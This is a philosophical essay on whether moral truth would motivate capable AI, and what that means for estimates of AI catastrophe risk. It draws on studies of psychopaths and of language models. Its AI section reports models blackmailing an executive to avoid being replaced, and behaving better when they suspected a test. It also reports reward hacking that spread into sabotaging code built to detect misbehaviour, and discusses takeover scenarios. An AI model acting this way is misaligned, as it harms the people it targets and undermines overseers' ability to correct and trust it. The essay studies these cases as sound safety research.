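More important for premise 3, the argument gives no reason to think people would be safe even if it succeeds. The post predicts that the goal that wins will be more intelligence, not human morality, and says that a real superintelligence might not care whether we survive. An AI that wants ever more intelligence needs matter and energy as much as one that wants paperclips.

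Selection by people might do better. A commenter on another forum post, *orthogonality is expensive*, suggests that there would be evolutionary pressure towards friendliness if progress is very slow, the AI isn't deceptive, and people delete systems that try to do bad things. This argument depends heavily on the AI not being deceptive, because once systems can tell when someone is watching, deletion also favours the ones that misbehave only in private.

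### Patients who lost the motive and kept the knowledge

Psychologists have studied people who seem to understand morality but lack the motivation to act on it. The clearest cases are patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect emotion with decisions. *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy due to ventromedial frontal damage* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) describes a man known as EVR, who had been successful at work and respected in his community until surgeons removed a tumour. Afterwards he was as intelligent as before, but he lost his job, savings and marriage. He did as well as healthy people or better on tests of social knowledge, including one of reasoning about moral dilemmas.

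In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies uses such patients to argue against judgement internalism. She says they make ordinary moral judgements, because they kept the moral knowledge and vocabulary they had before the injury. But they seem to lack the motivation, and they don't show the change in skin conductance that emotionally charged pictures produce in most people. If she is right, someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it.

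Kennett and Fine (2008) reply, in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, that answering questions about imaginary people is different from judging, at the moment of decision, what you yourself ought to do. EVR may be able to do only the first. He also made disastrous decisions about money, which suggests he had general trouble acting on what he knew rather than a particular indifference to morality.

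Another difficulty is that these patients' judgements are not entirely normal. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) describes later tests in which such patients agreed with healthy people about most dilemmas but were more willing to endorse acts like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five others. So losing the emotion appears to change some judgements as well.

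The most suggestive finding for AI may be about the age at which the damage happened. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike EVR, they did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Two patients are weak evidence, but the finding fits part of Railton's hypothesis, that people may need normal emotional responses to learn morality but can keep much of what they learned after losing those responses. A language model learns from the writing of people who had those responses, so it might get the moral knowledge without ever needing the feelings.

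### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths are a better test of whether someone can grow up understanding morality without caring about it, because we don't have to assume that they once cared. For a long time, the evidence seemed to show that they don't understand it. Neil Levy explains the main test of moral understanding in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014). Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it and that pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Some early studies found that psychopaths couldn't reliably draw this distinction. Oddly, the psychopaths in one small sample were too strict, treating breaches of convention as wrong even if someone in authority allowed them.

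That is what you might expect from prisoners trying to look reformed. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test, which leaves less room for this strategy. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' performance, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths *cannot* know what is morally wrong.

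Cima and colleagues went further, as their title suggests. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas, some about harming a person directly and others about doing so at a distance, for example by flipping a switch. All three groups endorsed the direct harms less often than the distant ones, and the differences between the groups were far from statistically significant. The psychopaths did seem emotionally unusual, because a standard stress test raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in theirs.

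The study's evidence is weaker than its title suggests, although "don't care" is a natural reading of the result. The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the other participants. On eight of the eleven dilemmas in which a direct harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were more willing on average to do the harm, and on four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The study also asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about choice and not about whether the act is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found that answers to these two questions can differ, so someone might think that pushing a person off a bridge is wrong and still say that he would do it.

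*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.16 for dilemmas like Cima's and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1 per cent in moral reasoning. On these tests, psychopaths understand morality nearly as well as other people.

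The tests may miss part of moral understanding. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, the standard dilemmas measure a grasp of abstract principles, which a person can apply without appreciating what it is like to be a victim. In that study, psychopathic traits did affect judgments about frightening people. Averages can also hide opposite effects, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite moral decisions.

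Psychopaths may also know what other people consider wrong and disagree, a possibility that "they know but don't care" leaves out. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers meant to separate disagreeing with society's standards from misunderstanding them. Some participants said whether they found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people merely misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy should have had the same relation to both sets of answers. The results suggest that psychopathic people understand those standards somewhat less well and also hold different standards of their own.

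None of this helps Railton much. If psychopaths do have general cognitive deficits, as he says, those deficits have left their moral understanding almost intact, so it is hard to argue that understanding morality and caring about it require each other. Cima and colleagues also mention brain scans of psychopaths outside prison who gave normal moral verdicts with less activity in the amygdala, which helps process fear, and more in a region associated with deliberate reasoning. Perhaps they calculate the answers that other people reach partly by feeling, and a machine could presumably do the same.

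Still, most people who understand morality care about it at least somewhat, so the two are correlated in humans. The cases of the patients and the psychopaths suggest that emotion is a large part of the reason. An AI has no human upbringing and may have no emotions, so we can't assume that the correlation carries over. The best reason to think it might is that today's AI systems learn to imitate people, most of whom care about morality.

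### AI models that call an act wrong and do it

Language models are easier to test than prisoners, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and read what it writes before it acts. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, tested 16 models from several developers by giving each one control of a fictional company's email account. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Nobody had told the models to threaten him, but in one version Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

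Before blackmailing someone, some of the models wrote that blackmail was unethical, then argued that the situation called for it anyway. They understood the request and recognized that someone would object. Instructions not to harm people or exploit personal information made blackmail less common but did not stop it. We would say that a person who behaved this way knew it was wrong.

The researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and a model might treat such a neat plot as fiction. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it said that it was being tested. So play-acting doesn't seem to explain the result, although a model that was playing a character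 might also say that the situation was real.

Later models did better on this kind of test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reports far less of this misconduct. But the model also often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and some of the misconduct came back when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Good behaviour that depends on expecting to be tested isn't much evidence of moral motivation, though even with those representations suppressed, the model did no worse than earlier ones.

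In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models ordinary work with a performance target, in 40 scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help to meet it. The rate of rule-breaking ranged from about 1 to about 71 per cent across the models, and was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable in the group. When the researchers later asked the same models to assess what they had done, the models often recognised it as unethical.

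We can't conclude from these tests alone that the models are amoralists. An internalist can deny that the models made any moral judgement and say that they only produced the sentences people use to express one. A judgement given afterwards, in answer to a direct question, might also have played no part in the model's thinking at the time, just as someone might see only the next morning that a joke was cruel. But premise 3 is a prediction, so it matters less whether the models' statements were real moral judgements than whether they were a good guide to what the models did, and in these tests they were a poor guide.

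### When one bad lesson spreads

Models' values seem to be connected to one another. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The training data contained no discussion of ethics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never gave malicious answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, training on the same code no longer had this effect. The model had apparently learned from the original examples to be the sort of agent that secretly harms its users, and this affected its answers on other subjects.

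This supports part of what Railton says. A model that learns from human text seems to pick up a general idea of good and bad conduct, so that changing its behaviour in one respect changes it in others. But it counts against the part that most threatens premise 3, the claim that caring about ethics is bound up with general ability. If that were true, a model that turned malicious should also have become noticeably less capable. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice. The models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, yet 99 per cent of what they wrote was still coherent. Their values changed a great deal without any obvious collapse in ability, although coherence is a weak test of ability, and nobody knows whether such a model could carry out a long and difficult plan as well as before.

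The same thing can happen without anyone choosing harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating would earn the reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect its own misbehaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared.

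So the model's understanding that cheating is wrong made its behaviour worse. It "knew" it was doing wrong, and seems to have inferred from this what sort of agent it was. This connects moral understanding to motivation, but not in the way optimists hoped. The connection could also help people, because if bad lessons spread then good ones may too, and developers who teach honesty in a few settings might get it in many.

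All this evidence concerns systems that learned from human text and that people could still switch off or retrain. A far more capable system might learn mostly from its own experience, and might then draw its ideas of good and bad conduct much less from ours. We can't tell from the improvement since Claude Opus 4 what greater understanding would do by itself, because Anthropic was also training its later models to behave better.

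## Would an AI moved by moral truth spare humanity?

Tests on people and language models give little reason to expect that greater intelligence will bring moral motivation. But suppose every sufficiently intelligent AI does learn the moral truth and always acts on it, which Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. A realist would then have three of the four conditions she needs. The fourth is that acting on the moral truth would leave people alive and in control of their future, and that depends on what the moral truth is. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), people's best guesses about morality so far are often "not human-compatible".

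### A universe full of pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarians hold that an action is right if and only if no other available action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines that they are correct and that a superintelligence acts accordingly (Häggström quotes the passage at length in his 2014 blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends II*). The AI would turn everything within reach into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Hedonium might consist of computers running pleasant experiences. The AI would probably take us apart to make it, because human brains also have to find food, remember names and worry about money, which makes them an inefficient source of pleasure. Simulated brains would waste computing power on the same things.

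Our happiness would not protect us if hedonium produced more pleasure per kilogram. Let *h* be the pleasure, minus suffering, that a kilogram of human being produces each second, and *k* the same figure for hedonium. If the AI painlessly converts a mass *m* of people into hedonium that lasts for a time *t*, it adds (*k* − *h*)*mt* of net pleasure compared with leaving them as they are. This is positive whenever *k* is greater than *h*. The AI would convert people into hedonium just as a paperclip maximiser would convert them into paperclips, but on this theory it would be right to do so.

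The case assumes that computers can feel pleasure. If only living tissue can, the AI could grow tissue that felt only pleasure, and people would still be in the way. The case also doesn't require an AI powerful enough to rebuild the universe. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* imagines an AI that controls some of the American military's weapons. The AI concludes that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure.

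Häggström adds a variant in which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. Any world with sentient beings then has a negative total of pleasure minus suffering. A world without them has a total of zero, which is the best available, so the AI tries to exterminate everything that can feel. Most people say they are happy on the whole, but he thinks we may have evolved to be deluded about this. That is somewhat plausible, because people could easily misjudge the balance of forty years, even though they can hardly be wrong about whether a tooth hurts now.

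### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom doesn't want people to accept this fate, and he suggests a compromise. The AI could convert almost the whole accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to pleasure and leave one small preserve, say the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. People could build civilizations there that might last for billions of years. He admits that anyone who prefers this outcome doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thinks they can still give morality great weight.

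Häggström disagrees because the other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. That choice might be between 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings and 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones, in which case choosing the former would be far worse than any immoral act in history. He compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder on the ground that more than seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference and doesn't know what he would do himself. He objects only to the claim that the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

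If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, he is right about the size of the loss. Bostrom could answer that we also judge people by the share of morality's demands they are willing to meet. A billionaire who gives away $99 billion of her $100 billion takes charity seriously, even though the last billion could have saved many lives.

A bigger limitation of the compromise is that somebody has to be able to choose the AI's values. Häggström concludes that if hedonistic utilitarianism and the Tall Order are both true, building a superintelligence would doom us. Designers could program it to leave the Milky Way alone, but it would drop that instruction once it saw that following it was wrong. They could make the instruction last only if the Tall Order were false. So when morality requires hedonium, people would be safer if the orthogonality thesis were true.

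### Would rights protect people?

According to other moral theories, people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even to bring about something better. Strict versions forbid killing one innocent person to save a million, so they also forbid killing everybody to make hedonium. If such a theory is true, an AI that acts on moral truth won't deliberately kill us, but it might still take over. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an AI whose moral code forbids killing need not give priority to human wellbeing, so our lives might not improve in a world increasingly shaped by and for AIs. To protect human control as well, morality would have to include something like a right of people to govern themselves.

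Less strict theories may not protect even our lives, as D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues. He is discussing AI systems that people have equipped with a moral theory, but the same reasoning applies if the theory is true and the AI discovers it. Many defenders of rights now hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone, though not infinitely stronger. This seems harmless, but it leads to an argument against having children:

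1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a harm, and causing the pleasure is a benefit.
3. Harming someone is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. For the child, they probably aren't.
5. So having a child is wrong.

An AI that accepted this conclusion might only refuse to help with fertility treatment. On the usual view, a duty not to harm governs each agent's own acts, so the AI wouldn't be allowed to kill people merely to stop *them* from having children. But it might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies, which would make it partly responsible for creating perhaps 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>38</sup> new beings. Some philosophers think an agent should break a duty now if that is the only way to stop itself from breaking it many more times later. On their view, the AI should painlessly kill the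 roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people alive. On a stricter view, it might instead sterilise everyone or persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

The third step of the argument looks weak, because we don't usually require benefits to be dramatically greater than harms when the same person receives both. Parents take a child to the dentist for a fairly modest benefit. D'Alessandro doesn't endorse the argument either, but he thinks that such theories are plausible enough for people to give them to an AI, and that a machine may follow a theory to a conclusion that would make a person doubt it.

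Some moral theories would leave humanity's survival to chance. John Taurek denied that the deaths of many are worse than the death of one, and some who agree with him would settle a choice between two groups by a weighted coin toss. D'Alessandro calculates that an AI choosing this way between extinction and the death of half the population would pick extinction one time in three.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that developers should train absolute constraints into AI systems for safety, whether or not morality contains any. But if the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence would keep such a constraint only if morality allowed it to. An absolute ban is also hard to apply to risks. Almost any act has some chance of killing someone, so an AI that refused every such risk could do almost nothing. If it refused only risks above some threshold, it would still need a way to choose when every option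 exceeded that threshold, for example between a thousand deaths and extinction.

A realist can reply that any theory which requires human extinction must be false, because we can be surer that killing everyone is wrong than of any theory. This is a sensible way to choose between theories, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that a superintelligence will discover moral truths that people have missed. If a superintelligence can correct our views about how to treat animals, for example, it might also correct our view that humanity should survive.

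### Resisting an AI that is right

Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They add that it might not involve harming anyone, since people might just stop having children. They also think that if extinction were best, it would be odd to keep calling it a "risk". They say that nobody who warns about AI holds that extinction is the best solution but a sad one for us, but Häggström cites the Milky Way passage as coming very close to that position.

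In a footnote, Dung says that if human extinction is morally good, we probably ought not to resist an AI that causes it. If "ought" means "morally ought", a utilitarian will find this hard to deny. It is less clear for someone who believes in rights, because on that view an outcome can be good even though nobody may kill to bring it about. Bostrom has also become warier of putting humanity first. His draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that caring only about the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth may be objectionable and unwise, like selfishness in a person.

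D'Alessandro thinks resistance could be reasonable even if the AI is right. One reason draws on Dale Dorsey's view that morality is only one of the things that bear on what we should do. In Dorsey's example, Andrea can go to a distant college or stay near home, where she could support her struggling family. Only staying has a moral reason in its favour, but Dorsey thinks she may go because the college matters so much to her plans. Perhaps people may likewise put their own survival first. But Andrea's family would lose some emotional support, whereas the hedonium at stake could contain 10<sup>45</sup> happy beings, so the example gives only weak support for resisting the AI.

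D'Alessandro's other example is from Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens who understand that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought we would be right to fight them, out of something like loyalty to humanity. His view is easier to accept in everyday cases. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, mentions our wanting to rescue someone from a burning building just because they are human. But if this loyalty is a real moral reason, an AI that knew the whole moral truth would know about it too. It might conclude that it should remove us and that we should resist, just as a mother may be right to hide her son from soldiers who are right to look for him.

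The most practical reason to resist is that nobody could be sure the AI was right. D'Alessandro points out that we can be no more confident in a morally trained AI than we are that its rules are correct, the training worked, it applies the rules correctly, and its approximations are good when it can't apply them directly. If each of these has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent.

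The Tall Order removes some of these doubts, because the AI would find the correct rules by itself. But people would still have to know that the Tall Order was true and that this particular AI was intelligent enough for it to apply. A paperclip maximiser that wanted people to stop resisting would also claim to be acting on the moral truth. People who resist can change their minds later, whereas extinction is permanent. If the AI is right, a thousand years of delay would use up only a small share of the billions of years that the hedonium might last. So Dung may be correct about what we ought to do if extinction is good, but it could still be unreasonable to stand aside when an AI says that extinction is good.

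### Danger may come before moral insight

The Tall Order applies only to sufficiently intelligent agents. A realist has to limit it in this way because people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. She can therefore claim only that moral truth will always move minds more intelligent than any we have met. But an AI could be dangerous without being that intelligent. The danger depends on whether it can defeat human defences, and Dung thinks it could do that by surpassing people in a few strategically important fields.

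Let *d* be the lowest level of ability at which an AI could overpower humanity, and *s* the level at which moral truth is certain to move it. The Tall Order implies that *s* exists, but this protects people only if *s* is no higher than *d*. Otherwise, an AI between the two levels could kill everyone before reaching *s*.

A rapid intelligence explosion might carry an AI from *d* to *s* within days, but that might be long enough for it to release a deadly virus. The AI might also choose to stay below *s*. If a paperclip maximiser suspected that becoming more intelligent would make it moral, it would expect to make fewer paperclips afterwards. It would have the same reason to avoid further improvement as Gandhi has to refuse the pill that would make him a murderer.

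The best reply is that moral insight comes early, since humans already have it. A six-year-old, who could not take over the world, already knows that killing people is wrong. An AI would need to learn only this to be safe, not the answers to difficult moral questions. Language models trained on human writing seem to learn it well before they could overpower anyone.

The reply succeeds for moral knowledge but not for motivation, because people sometimes kill while knowing that it is wrong. Any level at which moral knowledge always overrides other motives must therefore be above the human level, so we can't use people to show that *s* is low. And *d* may not be far above the human level, since a million copies of an AI with ordinary human abilities, working without sleep, might be enough to overpower us.

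*s* and *d* also don't lie on a single scale. Häggström notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and an AI could be far ahead of people in biology or computer hacking long before it reached whatever moral understanding the realist has in mind.

If an AI gained moral insight late, it could still repair some kinds of damage. It might hand back control it had seized, so the loss of control would not be permanent, but it could not bring back the dead.

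### Which catastrophes remain

Even if the Tall Order is true, it excludes only some of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Scenario | Could it happen if the Tall Order is true? |
| --- | --- |
| A superintelligence kills everyone for a goal that it knows is immoral | No |
| A dictator orders a superintelligence to commit an atrocity, and it obeys | No, because it would refuse |
| A superintelligence replaces people with happier beings | Yes, if morality requires this |
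| A superintelligence takes permanent control and treats people well | Yes, if morality permits this |
| A superintelligence lets a weaker AI kill everyone | Yes, if morality doesn't require it to intervene |
| An AI below level *s* kills everyone, by itself or on human orders | Yes, whatever morality requires |

The last case is the hardest for a realist to dismiss. She can rule out the previous three by arguing that morality protects human life and self-government and requires a superintelligence to defend them. But no moral theory, even one that protects people, shows that an AI will be moved by morality before the AI becomes dangerous.

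## How much should uncertainty about metaethics lower the estimated risk?

Few people could reasonably be certain that moral truth would motivate every highly capable AI, or that it wouldn't. The argument for AI catastrophe can allow for this uncertainty because its conclusion is about risk. Häggström, for example, considers what he calls the Tall Order, the claim that every sufficiently intelligent AI learns the moral truth and acts on it. He is sceptical of this claim but thinks a rational person should give it a probability strictly between zero and one. This possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero, and he concludes that superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk.

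The reasoning is sound, but it establishes little by itself, because one in a trillion is also more than zero. Häggström knows that people tend to hear "nonzero" as "very small", so he adds that his own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is close to the 10 per cent that Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020). He also denies that he is making an argument like Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss is supposed to settle what to do. We need some arithmetic to see whether uncertainty about metaethics could reduce an estimate like 10 per cent to a negligible one.

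### Weighting the views

Let *p* be the probability that some view on which a capable AI would always be moral is true, whether that is the Tall Order or a Kantian equivalent. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the risk of catastrophe if such a view is true and *q*<sub>0</sub> the risk if none is. Then

risk = *p* × *q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *q*<sub>0</sub>.

*q*<sub>1</sub> is above zero because an AI might become dangerous before it gained moral insight, or morality might not protect people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 0.2, *q*<sub>0</sub> is 10% and *q*<sub>1</sub> is 2%. The risk is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%, so a one-in-five chance that moral truth would make AI safer lowers the risk by less than a fifth.

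We can rewrite the formula as *q*<sub>0</sub> − *p*(*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>), so whatever the other numbers are, the risk falls by at most the fraction *p*, and by that much only if *q*<sub>1</sub> is zero. To halve her estimate on metaethical grounds, someone has to think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that moral truth would move every capable AI. For example, a pessimist who is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe if no such view is true, but gives these views a 50 per cent chance and thinks they would remove the danger completely, should put the risk at about 50 per cent.

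People can easily apply the discount twice. *q*<sub>0</sub> is the risk if no such view is true, but people who say "10 per cent" usually mean an overall estimate, which already includes any chance that the AI will turn out to be moral. If someone's overall estimate is 10 per cent, and she accepts 0.2 for *p* and 2 per cent for *q*<sub>1</sub>, then her *q*<sub>0</sub> must already be 12 per cent, and her overall estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

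The formula also sorts metaethical views into just two groups, though some views might lower the risk only a little. If moral judgements always bring a weak motive, an AI might spare people when doing so barely interfered with its other goals. We can give each view its own probability and its own risk, multiply the two, and add up the results. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 4 per cent to views on which the AI would be moral, with a risk of 2 per cent, and 30 per cent to views on which it would be slightly reluctant to harm people, with a risk of 8 per cent. If the risk on the remaining views is 10 per cent, the total is about 9.1 per cent. All of these risk figures should take into account the chance that training will give an AI an ordinary concern for people, because that chance doesn't depend on which metaethical view is true.

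### Can a survey of philosophers supply *p*?

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Dung cites, gives a rough way to estimate *p*. Among specialists in metaethics, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On moral motivation, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80 per cent towards externalism. If an AI would be moral whenever realism and internalism are both true, multiplying 0.6535 by 0.4118 puts *p* at about 27 per cent. This calculation treats the shares of specialists as probabilities and assumes that the two views are independent.

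The multiplication assumes that realists are just as likely as other philosophers to be internalists. Without that assumption, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent, if the same people answered both questions. If realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, as Dung thinks, the true share is below 27 per cent.

The LessWrong post *how many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis* gives a direct count from the public answers to the 2009 PhilPapers survey. About 34 per cent of respondents with definite opinions combined realism with internalism. That is higher than 27 per cent, but the count leaves out everyone who was undecided or gave some other answer. If we leave them out of Dung's figures too, realism has about 72 per cent and internalism about 48 per cent, and the product is also about a third. The two surveys covered different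 groups, so we shouldn't read much into the match, but the higher figure is no evidence that realists favour internalism.

Even a perfect count of philosophers who hold both views would not give us *p*, because universal moral motivation is a much stronger claim than internalism. The LessWrong post treats everyone who holds both views as rejecting the orthogonality thesis, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that many respondents probably had humans in mind. That commenter had some sympathy for realism and thought that moral judgements almost always motivate humans, but still accepted the orthogonality thesis for AI. The post's author agreed that the objections were correct and important, and said that the share of philosophers who accept the thesis might be anywhere between 50 and 80 per cent.

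People can also reject the orthogonality thesis for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Another commenter mentioned the writer Nick Land, who thinks the only real purposes are ones such as self-preservation and gathering resources, which Bostrom treats as means to other ends. If Land is right, a paperclip maximiser is unlikely, but people are no safer. So the share of philosophers who reject orthogonality would not give us *p* either.

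The survey's wording adds to the difficulty. On its results page, the whole question is "Moral motivation: internalism or externalism?" A conditional internalist would probably answer "internalism", though her view may imply nothing about a paperclip maximiser. Among all the philosophers who responded, not just specialists, about 12 per cent were undecided and 6 per cent said the question was too unclear to answer.

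Philosophers' views also shifted between 2009 and 2020. In comparable departments, support for internalism fell from about 35 to 30 per cent, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent. Anyone who took *p* from the survey would have had to raise their estimate of AI risk as a result. That would be reasonable if philosophers had learned something about how minds in general must work, but a change in which philosophers hold the jobs would be a poor reason to raise the estimate.

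It is better to estimate *p* from the claims it depends on. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone gives realism a 65 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, she gives an 80 per cent chance that a very capable AI would know the moral truth. If it would, she gives a 15 per cent chance that this knowledge would motivate every such AI, and if so, a 50 per cent chance that this motive would always override the others. Multiplying these gives a *p* of about 4 per cent. With the same *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> as before, the risk is 9.7 per cent. She would have to add something to *p* for Kantian constructivism, but with numbers like these, the earlier figure of 0.2 was too favourable to the optimist.

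### If nothing matters, is anything lost?

So far we have weighted every possibility by its probability. Some philosophers think we should make an exception for the possibility that nothing matters. Jacob Ross argued in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) that if a theory implies that no option is better than any other, we can set it aside when deciding what to do, because we lose nothing by ignoring it if it is true. Someone might apply this to AI as a wager on moral realism. She reasons that if there are no moral truths, then nothing matters, and it isn't bad if everyone dies. She concludes that she should base her precautions on how likely a catastrophe is *if* moral truths exist.

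Oddly, this makes the risk look smaller, because the views on which moral truth would protect us are among those on which it exists. Suppose that she gives realism 60 per cent and counts within it every view that makes the AI moral. (Kantian constructivism fits here well enough, since things matter on that view too.) These views had 20 per cent of her total confidence, so within realism they have 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. The risk inside realism is therefore

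⅓ × 2% + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 7.3%,

compared with 8.4 per cent when she counts every possibility.

If she is choosing between funding AI safety and funding famine relief, the 60 per cent chance that realism is true makes no difference to her choice, because the catastrophe and the famine would each matter only if realism is true. Multiplying 7.3 per cent by 0.6 would lower the figure for the catastrophe to 4.4 per cent, but she would have to multiply the figure for the famine by 0.6 as well.

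The wager changes the risk by only about one percentage point here because most of her confidence in realism is in versions where moral truth would not make every capable AI moral. The change is much larger for someone who thinks that moral truths would make every capable AI moral if they existed. In the table, *q*<sub>0</sub> stays at 10 per cent and *q*<sub>1</sub> at 2 per cent.

| Confidence in realism | Part of it on views that make the AI moral | Risk, counting every possibility | Risk if realism is true |
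| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

The last row could describe a follower of Mackie, the error theorist who thought that objective values would have to motivate anyone who knew them. If she accepted the wager, she would believe the chance of catastrophe was about 9 per cent but take precautions as if it were about 3 per cent. It seems unwise for her to be so much less careful because of a theory she is 90 per cent sure is false.

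The wager also has a technical problem, which William MacAskill raised in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013). If nihilism is true, survival and extinction have no value at all, not even zero. An expected value is a sum over all the possibilities, and a sum with an undefined term is itself undefined. So even a 1 per cent chance of nihilism would leave her with no expected value for any option. She can leave nihilism out of the sum, but then she needs an argument for doing so, and MacAskill doesn't think Ross's succeeds.

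Anti-realists can make the more basic objection that things can matter even if realism is false. An expressivist like Blackburn has no reason to ignore the possibility that expressivism is true, because he can think that human extinction would be terrible even then. Even an error theorist can want her children to live. If she is deciding how much to spend on protecting them, the relevant risk is 8.4 per cent, because a catastrophe would kill them whether or not moral truths exist.

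We can also compromise by giving the possibilities without realism some fraction *w* of their normal weight. In the 60 per cent example, the risk to use is then

(0.6 × 7.33% + 0.4*w* × 10%) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*w*).

This gives 8.4 per cent if *w* is 1, 7.3 per cent if *w* is 0, and 8 per cent if *w* is one half. Nobody has a good way to choose *w*, since that would require comparing how much a death matters to an expressivist with how much it matters to a realist. The choice makes little difference in this example, but it would make a large difference to Mackie's follower, who should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on *w*.

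### Can a philosophical thesis have a probability?

All of this assumes that we can sensibly give the Tall Order a probability. Häggström isn't sure how to do this, since the Tall Order may not be the kind of empirical claim that standard decision theory is about. If it is true, it is probably true of every possible mind, and if it is false, it could never have been true. Standard probability theory gives necessary truths a probability of one, and so seems to leave no room for doubt about them.

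But people can sensibly be unsure about necessary truths. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably give a 10 per cent chance that it is 7. Häggström mentions logical induction, a mathematical method for giving probabilities to such claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, as a tool that might be needed. He thinks his own argument is rough enough to do without it, which is right if the conclusion is only that the risk stays above zero. An exact probability is harder to justify for the Tall Order than for a digit of pi. About a tenth of the digits of pi calculated so far are 7s, and we can check a guess about the next one. But we have no record of how often claims like the Tall Order turn out to be true, so nobody knows whether the people who give it 5 per cent are better judges than those who give it 30.

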